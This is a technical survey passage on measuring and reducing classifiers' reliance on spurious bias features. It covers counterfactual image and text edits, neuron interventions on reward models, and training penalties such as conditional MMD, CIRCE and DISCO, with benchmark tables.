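Goyal and colleagues first tested the idea on images of a single bar. The class was the bar's direction and the bias feature was its color, which they could change exactly. The table compares the causal concept effect with the raw gap in output between red and green bars. The last column shows the gap for a perfect classifier that ignores color, assuming equally large classes.

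| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | Causal concept effect | Raw gap | Raw gap if color is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The raw gap is almost the same as it would be for a classifier that ignored color, so the gap mostly reflects the dataset. In another dataset, where 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, the network still learned to ignore color.

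### Generated images

Most features are harder to change than the color of a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from that list. The rebuilding network also receives the class and the value of the bias feature. One method generates two images from the same random list, one with the feature and one without. The other compresses a real image and rebuilds it with the feature's value switched.

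Both methods came close to the true effect of color in images of colored digits. For the bars and pasted objects, the first method was usually much more accurate when the feature was strongly associated with the class. For the bars in the last row of the table, the first method gave 0.59 and the second gave 0.30, while the true effect was 0.58. In photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted into almost all of one class, the estimates were 0.65 and 0.35, and the true effect was 0.69. For the bars in the 99% / 50% row, switching the color of real images gave an effect of only 0.04 instead of 0.39. A measured effect may therefore be small only because the edit was too weak.

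Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, add a causal graph of the image's attributes. Their method has three steps:

1. An encoder summarizes everything about the image that the listed attributes don't cover.
2. The chosen attribute gets its new value, and the graph's equations update any attributes that it causes.
3. A generator builds an image from the summary and the updated attributes.

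In one of their graphs, youth affects gray hair, so making a face older can also turn the hair gray. The measured effect of age then includes the part that comes through hair. The causal concept effect instead assumes that the other features stay as they were. An auditor has to decide which effect matters before choosing a method.

Dash and colleagues applied their method to a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as attractive or not. They started from 10,000 test images and, for each attribute they changed, used only the images that lacked it. Rebuilt images are never perfect copies, so they compared each altered image with a rebuilt version of the original, so that flaws in the rebuilding would affect both sides of the comparison. Their bias score is the share of images whose label changes from "not attractive" to "attractive" minus the share whose label changes the other way.

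| Change | Labels that changed | Of these, changed to "attractive" | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 44% | −0.009 |
| More brightness | 19.2% | 50% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 59% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 94% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94% | 0.164 |

Making the skin pale as well as changing the hair raised the score by 0.12 to 0.14, which is strong evidence that the classifier responds to skin tone. The result for blond hair with pale skin is unclear because the paper's table and text give opposite directions. Changing hair color alone changed 10% of the labels, but mirroring a face changed 7%, so the hair color result is not much more than the classifier's ordinary instability. Changing the brightness changed more labels than any other edit, but the changes in the two directions canceled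 out.

The edits can't show where the preference came from. If the people who labeled the photographs favored pale faces, a classifier that reproduced their labels exactly would also respond to skin tone.

### Gradual edits and property gradients

Comparing only two values of a feature can miss its effect. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) gives the example of a young person whose hair turns from brown to gray to white. A classifier might predict a higher age for gray hair but not for white, since some young people dye their hair platinum blond. Comparing only brown with white would then show no effect.

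They use an image-editing model that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". Raising a setting called the guidance scale makes the model follow the instruction more closely, so raising it in steps changes the image gradually. Their score, the *expected property gradient magnitude*, is the average size of the change in output per step. For a feature with only two values, it reduces to |f(X₁) − f(X₀)|, the absolute difference in output within one pair of images. Increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, whereas they can in the causal concept effect.

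Penzel and Denzler trained three classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs. One learned from all the images, one only from dark cats and light dogs, and one only from light cats and dark dogs. Darkening one dog's fur changed the answers of both biased classifiers but not of the one trained on all the images. But the scores were similar, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the one trained on all the images.

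The main edit had about 90 steps, so a score of 0.0099 means that the probability of "cat" moved by a total of about 90 percentage points. It never rose above 50%, so it must have gone both up and down. Even when the outputs were averaged over ten images of each animal, the first classifier's scores were between 50% and 70% of the biased classifiers' scores. Yet fur color was almost useless for telling cats from dogs in its training data, where 44% of the cats and 47% of the dogs were dark. Either it had learned to use fur color to some extent anyway, or the edits changed more than the color. It is therefore better to compare a classifier's score with another classifier's score on the same edits than with zero. Scores for different edits are harder to compare, because the change per step depends on how finely the edit is divided.

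The accompanying significance test can distinguish a systematic response from random noise, but it can't show that the named property caused the response. It shuffles the order of the outputs 10,000 times and checks whether the real sequence has an unusual score. A network's output usually changes smoothly when the image does, so almost any visible edit will pass. All the fur and background edits reported for these classifiers were significant, including one with an average change of 0.004 percentage points per step.

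Effects also differ between images. In a test of classifiers that label faces as young or old, graying one young person's hair often changed the label. Graying a second person's hair had almost no effect on any of the eight network designs. Penzel and Denzler suggest that other features linked to age, such as the second person's makeup, may have outweighed the hair.

### Pasted patches and a turntable

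Simpler edits can be more reliable than those made by an editing model. No malignant lesion in the skin-lesion archive has a colored patch beside it, so conditioning can't show what effect a patch would have there. Penzel and Denzler created images of this combination by blending patches into ten melanoma pictures, using five different patches for each.

The experiment covered four network designs. In the biased networks, which were trained on data in which half of the benign images had patches, the output moved by 0.21 to 0.53 percentage points per step, compared with at most 0.06 in networks trained without patches. On average, the patches changed the answer from melanoma to benign for three of the four biased networks. The exception was a vision transformer, which also had the smallest response per step of the four. Networks with general-purpose weights that had never been trained on lesions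 moved by 0.06 to 0.13, so some response to a large colored shape is normal. The biased networks responded much more strongly, which supports the view that they had learned to associate patches with benign lesions.

Researchers can also change the bias feature physically. Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and gave the pictures to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. Side views matched the correct animal best, and front and back views matched it worst. Such photographs have no editing flaws, but this approach works only for features that someone can change in front of a camera.

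### Rewritten texts

In text, changing a word often changes the meaning, so an edit has to remove the cue without changing the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava automate this in UNMASK. For natural language inference, UNMASK narrowed 625 candidate cues to ten, and a language model then rewrote sentences to remove them. A program checked that the cue was gone, and a second language model from a different developer checked that the label was still correct. UNMASK counted a cue as used by the classifier if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

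The cue most strongly associated with a label was "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never", "none" or "no" in the second. The paper treats it as a cue that neither BERT nor RoBERTa uses. But removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation words in general (7.9 points), which the paper counts as used. The two cues were classified differently because the first was tested on 27 pairs and the second on 421. The paper estimates that a test with 27 pairs had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so the result is weak evidence that the models ignore the cue.

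By this method, BERT used none of the 13 sentiment cues tested on film reviews, such as "superb" and "excellent". Removing a cue changed the output by less than one point on average. A small change is expected when the edits preserve the label, because a review that loses the word "superb" but stays positive must contain other praise.

The result for toxic comments is harder to interpret. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect for any cue. UNMASK counts these words as a shortcut, but an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, in which case the edit changed the target feature.

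Of 100 accepted edits that one person checked, 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. Some of the failed edits changed the meaning slightly, for example by replacing "never" with "rarely". The edits also removed several cues at once when they occurred together, so each measured effect is an upper limit on that cue's own contribution. For example, removing interjections along with other cues lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing only the interjections had no significant effect (p = 0.068).

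Pairs of texts can also be used to test methods that estimate effects without editing. *CEBaB* (2022) provides such pairs and compares the actual change in a model's output with the change each method predicts. Most of the methods tested did no better than a simple baseline.

### Changing neurons instead of the input

An auditor with access to a network's internal units, or neurons, can change those instead. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) does this with reward models, which score a chatbot's possible responses and help train it. Reward models often favor certain styles regardless of content. The study covers five style features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text.

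For each feature, the researchers found the neurons whose activity was most strongly correlated with it across 500 examples. They then fixed these neurons at their median values and compared the scores of two responses, x₁ and x₂:

CDE = r(x₁, m\*) − r(x₂, m\*)

Here r is the reward, m\* stands for the fixed values, and CDE is the controlled direct effect. The causal concept effect is the effect of changing only the bias feature, so it measures the bias pathway. The controlled direct effect is the difference in reward that remains when the whole response changes but one set of neurons is blocked. This remaining difference is meant to be the part due to content.

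That interpretation is correct only if the chosen neurons carry all of the style information and nothing else. Shinoda and colleagues selected them by correlation, which brings back the original problem. Helpful responses may also tend to be longer, so a neuron correlated with length may respond to helpfulness. Penzel and Denzler avoid changing neurons for similar reasons. One neuron often represents several properties, and people can check what changed in an edited image by looking at it, but they can't do this with altered neuron activity.

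The results suggest that the method removed little of the dependence on length. One reward model, FsfairX, chose the better response 95.1% of the time when it was the longer of the two and 77.9% of the time when it was the shorter. After the intervention, the figures were 95.3% and 78.0%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points. Simply subtracting a length penalty reduced the gap to about 8 points, although accuracy fell slightly when the better response was longer.

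Chatbots trained with the altered reward models improved on some measures. With FsfairX, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference chatbot rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. Its responses stayed about as long as before, so the improvement is not evidence that the intervention removed the length bias.

### Side effects of an edit

Some features can't be changed without changing others. Suppose a skin lesion covers 60 mm² to the left of its midline and 40 mm² to the right. Mirroring the left half makes the lesion symmetric but increases its area from 100 to 120 mm². Mirroring the right half reduces the area to 80 mm². Either edit also changes the border and the mix of colors, which dermatologists consider separately from symmetry. If the melanoma score falls, any of these changes could be the reason.

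Goyal and colleagues state the assumption behind this problem, that one can change a single feature and leave all others the same, and note that it fails when features exclude each other. An auditor could try both mirrored versions. If the score changes in the same way for both, area is a less likely explanation, but the border or the colors could still explain the change. Conditioning doesn't require creating an impossible image, because an auditor with enough data can compare real lesions of similar area that differ in symmetry.

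An editing model can also change the target feature unintentionally. Like the classifier, it learns from images, so if bicycles usually appear with cars, a request to add a bicycle may add a car as well. In the invented example, the first classifier ignores the bias feature and outputs "yes" for 90% of images with the target feature and 10% of those without it. Suppose that adding the bias feature also adds the target feature to 25% of the images that lack it, and that removing the bias feature also removes the target feature from 25% of the images that have it. The "yes" rate is then 60% after adding the bias feature and 40% after removing it. The apparent effect is 0.20, the same as the true effect for the second classifier, which does use the bias feature.

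Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for their generator. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and in their test with colored digits the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Changing a randomly assigned label should have almost no effect, and the effect was 0.003. The second check would miss the error in the invented example, because a random label isn't associated with anything that the generator might change along with it. A stricter check would test the same edits on a classifier trained on data where the two features are unrelated. If that classifier's output changes as much as the output of the classifier being audited, the edits probably change something besides the bias feature.

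Looking at the edited images also helps. When Penzel and Denzler instructed their editing model to change the background and leave the fur alone, it sometimes changed mainly the fur, and in one case it replaced the animal. They switched to a simple program that darkened or brightened pixels near the edges. The classifier trained on all the images still labeled some of the edited dogs as cats, possibly because the program had also altered parts of the dogs.

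Finally, an edited image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may respond to a visible seam or an odd texture instead of the feature. Dash and colleagues guard against this by using rebuilt images on both sides of the comparison. People in their evaluation could not tell the altered images from the rebuilt ones, but a classifier may still detect differences that people miss. For pasted patches, a useful control would be to paste ordinary skin in the same place, which would create a similar seam without the colored shape.

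### When conditioning and editing disagree

The methods depend on different assumptions, so using more than one can reveal errors.

| Comparison | What it needs | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Different images with the same target feature | Records of both features, and overlap | Coarse labels, or other features that accompany the bias feature |
| Generated images | A generator trained on labeled features, and sometimes a causal graph | Unwanted changes to the target feature, or a wrong graph |
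| Gradual edits | An editing model and someone to inspect the images | Unwanted changes, or edits that are too weak |
| Pasted or photographed changes | Suitable cut-outs or objects | Seams, or too few examples |
| Rewritten texts | A detectable cue and a check on the label | Changes in meaning or in other wording |
| Fixed neurons | Access to the network and a record of the bias feature | Neurons that also represent the target feature |

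If a conditional test finds a dependence but the edits have no effect, the classifier may be using something that correlates with the bias feature within the class. The edits may also have been too weak, or the auditor may have edited images in which the feature doesn't matter. If the edits have an effect but the test finds no dependence, the bias feature may hardly vary within the class, opposite effects may cancel out, the sample may be small, or the edits may have had side effects. Neither method is right by default, so the auditor should test these explanations next.

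Penzel and Denzler ran three conditional tests on three cat and dog classifiers, two of them biased. They used about 2,000 test images and measured the background by the brightness of the four corner pixels. By majority vote, only the biased classifiers used the background. But one test flagged all three classifiers and another flagged none, so the third test, partial correlation, decided every vote.

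Changing the brightness around the edges directly gave a different result. The output of the classifier trained on dark cats and light dogs changed by only 0.004 percentage points per step for cats and 0.015 for dogs, compared with 0.08 for cats and 0.29 for dogs in the classifier trained on all the images.

Lighting may explain this. A photograph taken in poor light has dark corners and makes the fur look darker, so a classifier that relies on fur color would give different scores to images with dark and light corners, even if it ignored the background. An auditor could test this by measuring the brightness of the fur and holding it fixed along with the class. If the dependence on the corners disappeared, the conditional test probably detected the classifier's use of fur color. If the dependence remained, the auditor should edit more than ten images of each animal before concluding that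 the background has no effect.

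## Can training close the bias pathway?

An auditor who finds that a classifier uses the bias feature B may want engineers to retrain it so that it doesn't. The most direct method adds the audit's criterion to the training objective:

L(Y, Ŷ) + λ · D(Ŷ, B | Y)

L is the ordinary prediction loss, which measures how far the outputs Ŷ are from the labels Y. D measures the dependence between Ŷ and the bias feature B among examples with the same label. It is zero if Ŷ ⊥ B | Y, the condition that makes a classifier causally stable under the assumptions given earlier. λ sets how much prediction loss the engineers will accept to reduce this dependence. Some methods apply the penalty to the network's internal features F instead of Ŷ. Training needs B only to compute the penalty, so the finished classifier takes only the image as input.

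Training changes the weights in small steps, so D has to change gradually with them. An ordinary independence test can't serve as D because it gives only a yes-or-no result. D also has to work on a mini-batch, the few dozen or few hundred examples that training processes at each step.

### Why the penalty has to hold the label fixed

Many earlier methods penalize the dependence between Ŷ and the bias feature B over the whole dataset. When B is correlated with the target feature T, this also penalizes correct use of T. In the invented dataset, the raw gap is 0.64 for the classifier that ignores B and 0.72 for the classifier that uses both features, so an unconditional penalty is almost as large for the first as for the second.

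Training can bring the raw gap to zero by making the classifier respond less to T or use B in the opposite direction. In this dataset, T is present in 90% of images with B and 10% of images without it. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" for 55% of images with both features, 95% of those with only T, 5% of those with only B and 45% of those with neither. Its raw gap is zero, but adding B to an image lowers the chance of a "yes" by 40 percentage points. Even a classifier that recognized T perfectly could classify at most 60% of this dataset correctly with a raw gap of zero, because it would have to output "yes" equally often with and without B.

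Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, prove the general point for linear relations. Suppose that B = αT + noise and Y = ζT, and that a network can recover T from the image. The best classifier then outputs Ŷ = ζT, and its covariance with the bias feature is

Cov(Ŷ, B) = ζα · Var(T)

For the best classifier, the unconditional covariance between Ŷ and B is zero only if T never varies, T and B are uncorrelated (α = 0), or the label doesn't depend on T (ζ = 0). On biased data, the best classifier therefore incurs an unconditional penalty, which training can reduce by weakening the response to T. The conditional version first subtracts from Ŷ and B the parts predictable from the label Y. Since Ŷ = Y for the best classifier, this leaves nothing of Ŷ, and the covariance is zero.

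A penalty of zero doesn't imply that the network ignores the bias feature. A network that memorizes every training label incurs no penalty, even if it uses the bias feature on new images. Memorization defeats an audit on training images in the same way.

The conditional penalty isn't right for every task either. Veitch and colleagues showed that the unconditional penalty is appropriate when the input causes the label and a common cause links B to the label. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove that no single fixed constraint works well for every kind of change between training and use. Their algorithm chooses constraints based on what the engineers know about how the data arose.

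### Crosses and squares, cats and dogs

Reimers and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on tiny images of a cross or a square. In training, every cross was green and every square violet, but shape and color were unrelated in the test set. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over 100 networks, for three measures of dependence.

| Measure of dependence | Shape is the target: unconditional | Conditional | Color is the target: unconditional | Conditional |
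|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.583 | 0.840 | 0.833 | 0.871 |
| HSIC | 0.744 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.868 |
| Maximum correlation | 0.757 | 0.854 | 0.807 | 0.867 |

Without a penalty, accuracy was 0.819 for shape and 0.791 for color. All six conditional versions were more accurate, and four of the six unconditional ones were less accurate. However, color matched shape in every training image, so the labels alone couldn't show which was the target. The researchers chose each method's settings on an unbiased validation set, which did contain that information.

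The next experiment used photographs of cats and dogs, with fur color as the bias feature. In each training set, the percentage of dogs with dark fur equaled the percentage of cats with light fur. The test set was balanced, and each result is an average over three networks.

| Dark-furred dogs and light-furred cats | No penalty | Unconditional HSIC | Conditional HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.800 | 0.759 | 0.801 |
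| 20% | 0.845 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| 30% | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| 40% | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.875 |
| 50% (no bias) | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.860 |
| 60% | 0.866 | 0.844 | 0.856 |
| 70% | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.859 |
| 80% | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.836 |
| 90% | 0.773 | 0.757 | 0.791 |

The conditional penalty scored higher than the unconditional one in all eight biased sets, by an average of 2.6 percentage points, but averaged only 0.9 points higher than no penalty. With 90% dark-furred dogs, the bias lowered an ordinary network's score by 8.6 points compared with balanced training, and the conditional penalty recovered 1.8 of those points. The experiment is good evidence that unconditional penalties do harm, but weaker evidence that conditional ones remove the dependence. At 0% and 100% dark-furred dogs, where fur color completely determined the class, every method scored about 0.6.

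### Ways to measure the dependence

*Adversarial* methods train a second network to predict the bias feature from the classifier's features, while the classifier learns to make that prediction fail. In a conditional version by Reimers and colleagues, two adversary networks transform F and B to maximize their partial correlation given the label, and the classifier learns to keep that maximum small.

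Seo and colleagues penalize the conditional mutual information I(F; B | Y). Estimating it as a difference between two quantities takes two extra networks, and the researchers expected this to make training unstable. They avoid the problem with the identity

I(F, Y; B) = I(F; B | Y) + I(Y; B)

The last term depends only on the dataset, so reducing the left side reduces the conditional mutual information by the same amount. One extra network is enough to estimate the left side. Training alternates between improving this estimate and changing the classifier to lower it.

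*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the distributions of two groups of outputs. It adds the average similarity of pairs within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs from different groups. With a suitable measure of similarity, the result is zero only if the distributions are the same. For two classes and a bias feature that is present or absent, Veitch and colleagues compute the MMD between outputs with and without the feature in each class, then add the two results. Computing this conditional MMD requires examples of every combination of class and bias feature in each mini-batch. In the Waterbirds training set, a random batch of 128 images contains an average of 1.5 waterbirds on land, and more than a fifth of batches this size contain none.

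The difficulty is worse if the label is continuous, such as the angle of a face, because few examples share the same value. The *Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion* (HSCIC), from *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2020), handles this case with regressions. It estimates the joint distribution of two variables given a third, and measures how far this is from the product of their separate distributions given the third. As a training penalty, it needs three regressions on Y. Two of them involve the network's features, which change during training, so those two have to be repeated for every batch.

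Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, found a way to do the only regression in advance. Their measure, CIRCE, rests on a result that F ⊥ B | Y holds exactly when

E[g(F) · (h(B, Y) − E[h(B, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. Only the part involving B has its average given Y subtracted, and that part doesn't change during training. For the simplest choice, let g be the output and h be B itself. In the invented dataset, B minus its class average is 0.1 for images with both features and −0.9 for those with only T. It is 0.9 for images with only B and −0.1 for those with neither. The average product with the output is 0 for the classifier that ignores B and 0.018 for the one that uses it. If we subtract only the overall average of B, the results are 0.16 and 0.18, which barely distinguish the two.

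CIRCE uses kernels, the similarity measures behind HSIC, to cover a wide range of functions at once. The regression still needs plenty of held-out data. Even in a favorable case under the paper's theory, its error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many examples.

### The DISCO estimator

Kavak and colleagues use *conditional distance correlation*, which asks whether examples that differ more in the bias feature also differ more in the output, among examples with similar labels. For a batch of n images, the calculation has five steps:

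1. Record the distance between every pair of outputs, aₖₗ = |ŷₖ − ŷₗ|, and between every pair of bias values, bₖₗ.
2. Take one image as a reference. Give each image k a weight wₖ that is larger the closer its label is to the reference label, and scale the weights to add up to 1. A setting called the bandwidth determines how close counts as close.
3. Center each table of distances by subtracting the weighted averages of its rows and columns and adding back the overall weighted average.
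4. Multiply the two centered tables entry by entry and take the weighted average. This is the local distance covariance. Divide it by the square root of the product of the two local distance variances, which come from multiplying each table by itself.
5. Repeat for the other reference images and average the results.

The result lies between 0 and 1, and in large samples it approaches zero only if Ŷ ⊥ B | Y. Step 3 uses a lot of memory because every reference image has its own weights and therefore its own centered tables. Computing them all at once requires n tables of n × n numbers. For a batch of 1,024 images, that is about 1.07 billion numbers, or 4.3 gigabytes, for the outputs alone. One version of the method, DISCOₘ, saves memory by using only a random 20% of the images as references.

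The other version, sDISCO, avoids storing the centered tables. The weighted rows and columns of a centered table add up to zero, so most terms vanish when we multiply out the product in step 4. Let āₖ = Σₗ wₗaₖₗ be the weighted average of row k and ā = Σₖ wₖāₖ the overall average, with b̄ₖ and b̄ defined in the same way. The local covariance is then

Σₖₗ wₖwₗaₖₗbₖₗ + ā · b̄ − 2 Σₖ wₖāₖb̄ₖ

Multiplying the n × n table of weights by the n × n table of distances gives the row averages for every reference image in one n × n table, and further products of this size give the remaining terms. Memory therefore grows with n² instead of n³, and a table for 1,024 images takes about 4 megabytes. The number of multiplications still grows with n³, but graphics processors do them quickly. On a processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, the direct calculation failed at a batch size of 1,024, while sDISCO took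 29 seconds per pass through the training data, about as long as the fastest alternatives.

### Hair color in CelebA

Seo and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, with gender as the bias feature. They compared ordinary training with Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. They measured bias as the conditional mutual information between the network's features and gender.

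| Training | Measured bias | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.435 | 53.2% | 95.1% | 0.48 |
| Ordinary with penalty | 0.111 | 67.4% | 94.5% | 0.31 |
| Group DRO | 0.409 | 77.6% | 94.2% | 0.17 |
| Group DRO with penalty | 0.045 | 85.4% | 94.0% | 0.09 |

The penalty cut the measured bias by 74%, but because the penalty directly targets that measure, the drop may overstate how much the outputs changed. The equal opportunity gap, the difference in true positive rates between men and women, fell by only 35%. Group DRO alone left the measured bias almost unchanged, yet it reduced the gap and raised worst-group accuracy more than the penalty did. Combining the penalty with group DRO gave the best results on all three measures.

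Doubling the penalty's weight lowered the measured bias further, from 0.111 to 0.046, but worst-group accuracy also fell, from 67.4% to 65.6%. Applying the penalty to the outputs instead of the features gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.7%.

### The 2026 comparison on six datasets

Kavak and colleagues compared their estimators with seven other methods. The first two columns give R², the share of variation that the predictions explain. The next three give balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, and the last gives worst-group accuracy. A dash means the method doesn't apply to that dataset.

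| Training | dSprites | Blob | YaleB | FairFace | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.417 | 0.281 | 0.607 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.616 |
| Adversarial | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.356 |
| Conditional MMD | – | – | – | 0.824 | 0.853 | 0.627 |
| HSCIC | 0.568 | 0.470 | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.853 | 0.716 |
| CIRCE | 0.606 | 0.748 | 0.681 | 0.822 | 0.894 | 0.516 |
| Group DRO | – | – | – | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.755 |
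| DISCOₘ | 0.688 | 0.759 | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.751 |
| sDISCO | 0.687 | 0.751 | 0.770 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.760 |
| Ordinary, on unbiased data | 0.757 | 0.889 | 0.976 | 0.904 | 0.908 | – |

The dSprites and Blob images are synthetic. In dSprites, the target determines a shape's vertical position, and the bias feature is the shape's horizontal position. In Blob, the target determines the brightness of one blob, and the bias feature is the brightness of another. In YaleB, the network predicts which way a face points, and the bias feature is the direction of the light. FairFace pairs labeled sex with skin tone. MNLI is a natural language inference task with negation words as the bias feature.

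On Waterbirds, sDISCO recovered 81% of the accuracy lost to the bias and CIRCE recovered 92%. On YaleB, sDISCO recovered only 44%. Penalties can also make matters worse, as CIRCE and adversarial training did on MNLI.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than their benefit over ordinary training. Kavak and colleagues suggest that CIRCE won on Waterbirds because they tried 125 combinations of settings for it and only 36 for each version of DISCO. But they list the same search ranges for CIRCE on all datasets, and CIRCE didn't win on the others. They also corrected an error in the sDISCO code before final publication, which raised its YaleB score from 0.694 to 0.770 and lowered its Blob score from 0.788 to 0.751.

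### Moving the shapes

Better accuracy on balanced data doesn't prove that a network ignores the bias feature. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the relevant conditional independences, those whose output never changes with the bias feature have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them. Satisfying the independences therefore gives little assurance of how close a network is to invariance.

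The dSprites images allow a direct check because a program draws them. In the earlier test with large and small shapes, Kavak and colleagues moved each shape to random positions and averaged the absolute change in the predicted probability of "large", so that increases and decreases couldn't cancel out. By this measure, training with sDISCO against both horizontal and vertical position nearly eliminated the classifier's sensitivity to position.

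The partial improvement when vertical position was hidden from the penalty is encouraging, but an engineer can't count on it. The penalty may not reduce the effect of a hidden bias feature at all if that feature is unrelated to the recorded one within each class.

### Costs in labels and accuracy

All of these penalties require a record of B for the training images, which Kavak and colleagues call a practical limit of their method. Choosing λ and the other settings well takes more data. For five of their six datasets, they selected models on an unbiased validation set, which a hospital with biased archives may not have.

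Seo and colleagues also tried a method that needs no record of B. At each step, it replaces a random 20% of the labels with wrong ones. The idea is that this noise weakens spurious correlations more than the relation the classifier should learn. On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy to 66.9%, almost as much as the penalty did, although the measured bias was still 0.286. On Waterbirds, with 10% noise, it reached only 58.2%, compared with 72.2% for the penalty and 52.3% for ordinary training.

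A classifier that stops using B must lose some accuracy on data with the original correlation, because B helps to predict the label there. In the invented example, accuracy falls from 90.5% to 90%. The loss can be larger if training also discards information about T, as HSCIC and CIRCE did in the earlier dSprites experiment on vertical position.

Coarse labels create a more serious problem. The earlier melanoma classifier uses only severity, but among patients with the same diagnosis, it scores older patients 0.12 higher on average because their lesions are more severe. Penalizing that gap would push training to ignore severity or to subtract 0.12 from older patients' scores. The subtraction would create a bias pathway where there was none. If the dataset records severity, engineers can avoid this by penalizing only score gaps between patients with the same diagnosis and severity.

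### Keeping part of the effect

Some correlated features also carry information that the classifier should use. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a film review that contains "8/10". The rating can mislead a classifier if the rest of the review is negative, but it helps when the text is ambiguous. They argue that the feature's effect on the output should equal its true effect on the label, τ, instead of zero. As a penalty, this is

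λ · (f(x, 1) − f(x, 0) − τ)²

where f(x, 1) and f(x, 0) are the outputs for the same text with and without the feature. Setting τ to zero gives full removal.

The method first estimates the feature's effect, τ, with a form of doubly robust estimation that learns the weights directly, without dividing by estimated probabilities. It then adds or removes the feature in the training texts, changes some of the labels to match the estimated effect, and trains on the original and altered texts together. In one simulation with poor overlap and a true effect of 50 percentage points, the estimate was off by 1.5 points, while the effect an ordinary classifier learned was off by 17.

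The table shows results for toxic comments, where the feature is the word "kill", and for film reviews, where it is a high numerical rating. Each pair gives overall accuracy, then the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and feature.

| Training | Toxic comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.4% / 65.2% | 89.0% / 56.3% |
| Effect set to zero | 78.9% / 65.9% | 89.3% / 68.0% |
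| Effect set to the estimate | 79.7% / 66.3% | 89.4% / 63.4% |
| Feature deleted from the text | 78.4% / 66.0% | 78.7% / 76.8% |
| Group DRO | 73.2% / 67.1% | 82.3% / 73.4% |

These results only partly support the argument. For toxic comments, keeping the estimated effect was better than setting it to zero by less than one point. For film reviews, setting the effect to zero gave the same overall accuracy and a group average 4.6 points higher. The method also assumes that annotators choose the label after reading the text. The film labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so "8/10" in a review reports the label rather than causing it. Bansal and Sharma acknowledge that their causal assumptions may not hold for this dataset.

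Another approach is to adapt the use of a spurious feature to each environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) starts with a classifier that uses only features whose relation to the label is stable across several training environments. In a new environment, this classifier predicts labels for unlabeled images, with some errors. A second classifier learns to predict those labels from the unstable features, and a formula corrects for the errors. The method then combines the two classifiers' predictions.

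Suppose the stable classifier gives every image a probability of either 75% or 25%, and both are accurate. If the classes are equally common and we draw labels at random from these probabilities, 62.5% of them will be correct. Suppose also that 90% of red images in the new environment belong to class 1. The drawn labels will put only 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 60% of the red images in class 1. The correction recovers the true figure:

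(0.60 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.90

Adapting the use of unstable features to a new environment works if the stable and unstable features are independent given the label and the stable classifier's probabilities are accurate. In a test with colored digits, where the relation between color and class reversed after training, ordinary training reached 27.9% accuracy and the stable classifier reached 70.6%. Adapting the use of color raised accuracy to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labeled data from the new environment. On photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adapting raised accuracy by two to three percentage points.

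However, average accuracy is not always the right goal. If most patients with a pneumothorax at a new hospital have a chest drain, this method would learn to rely on drains there. Its average accuracy might rise, but it would give lower scores to patients with an untreated pneumothorax.
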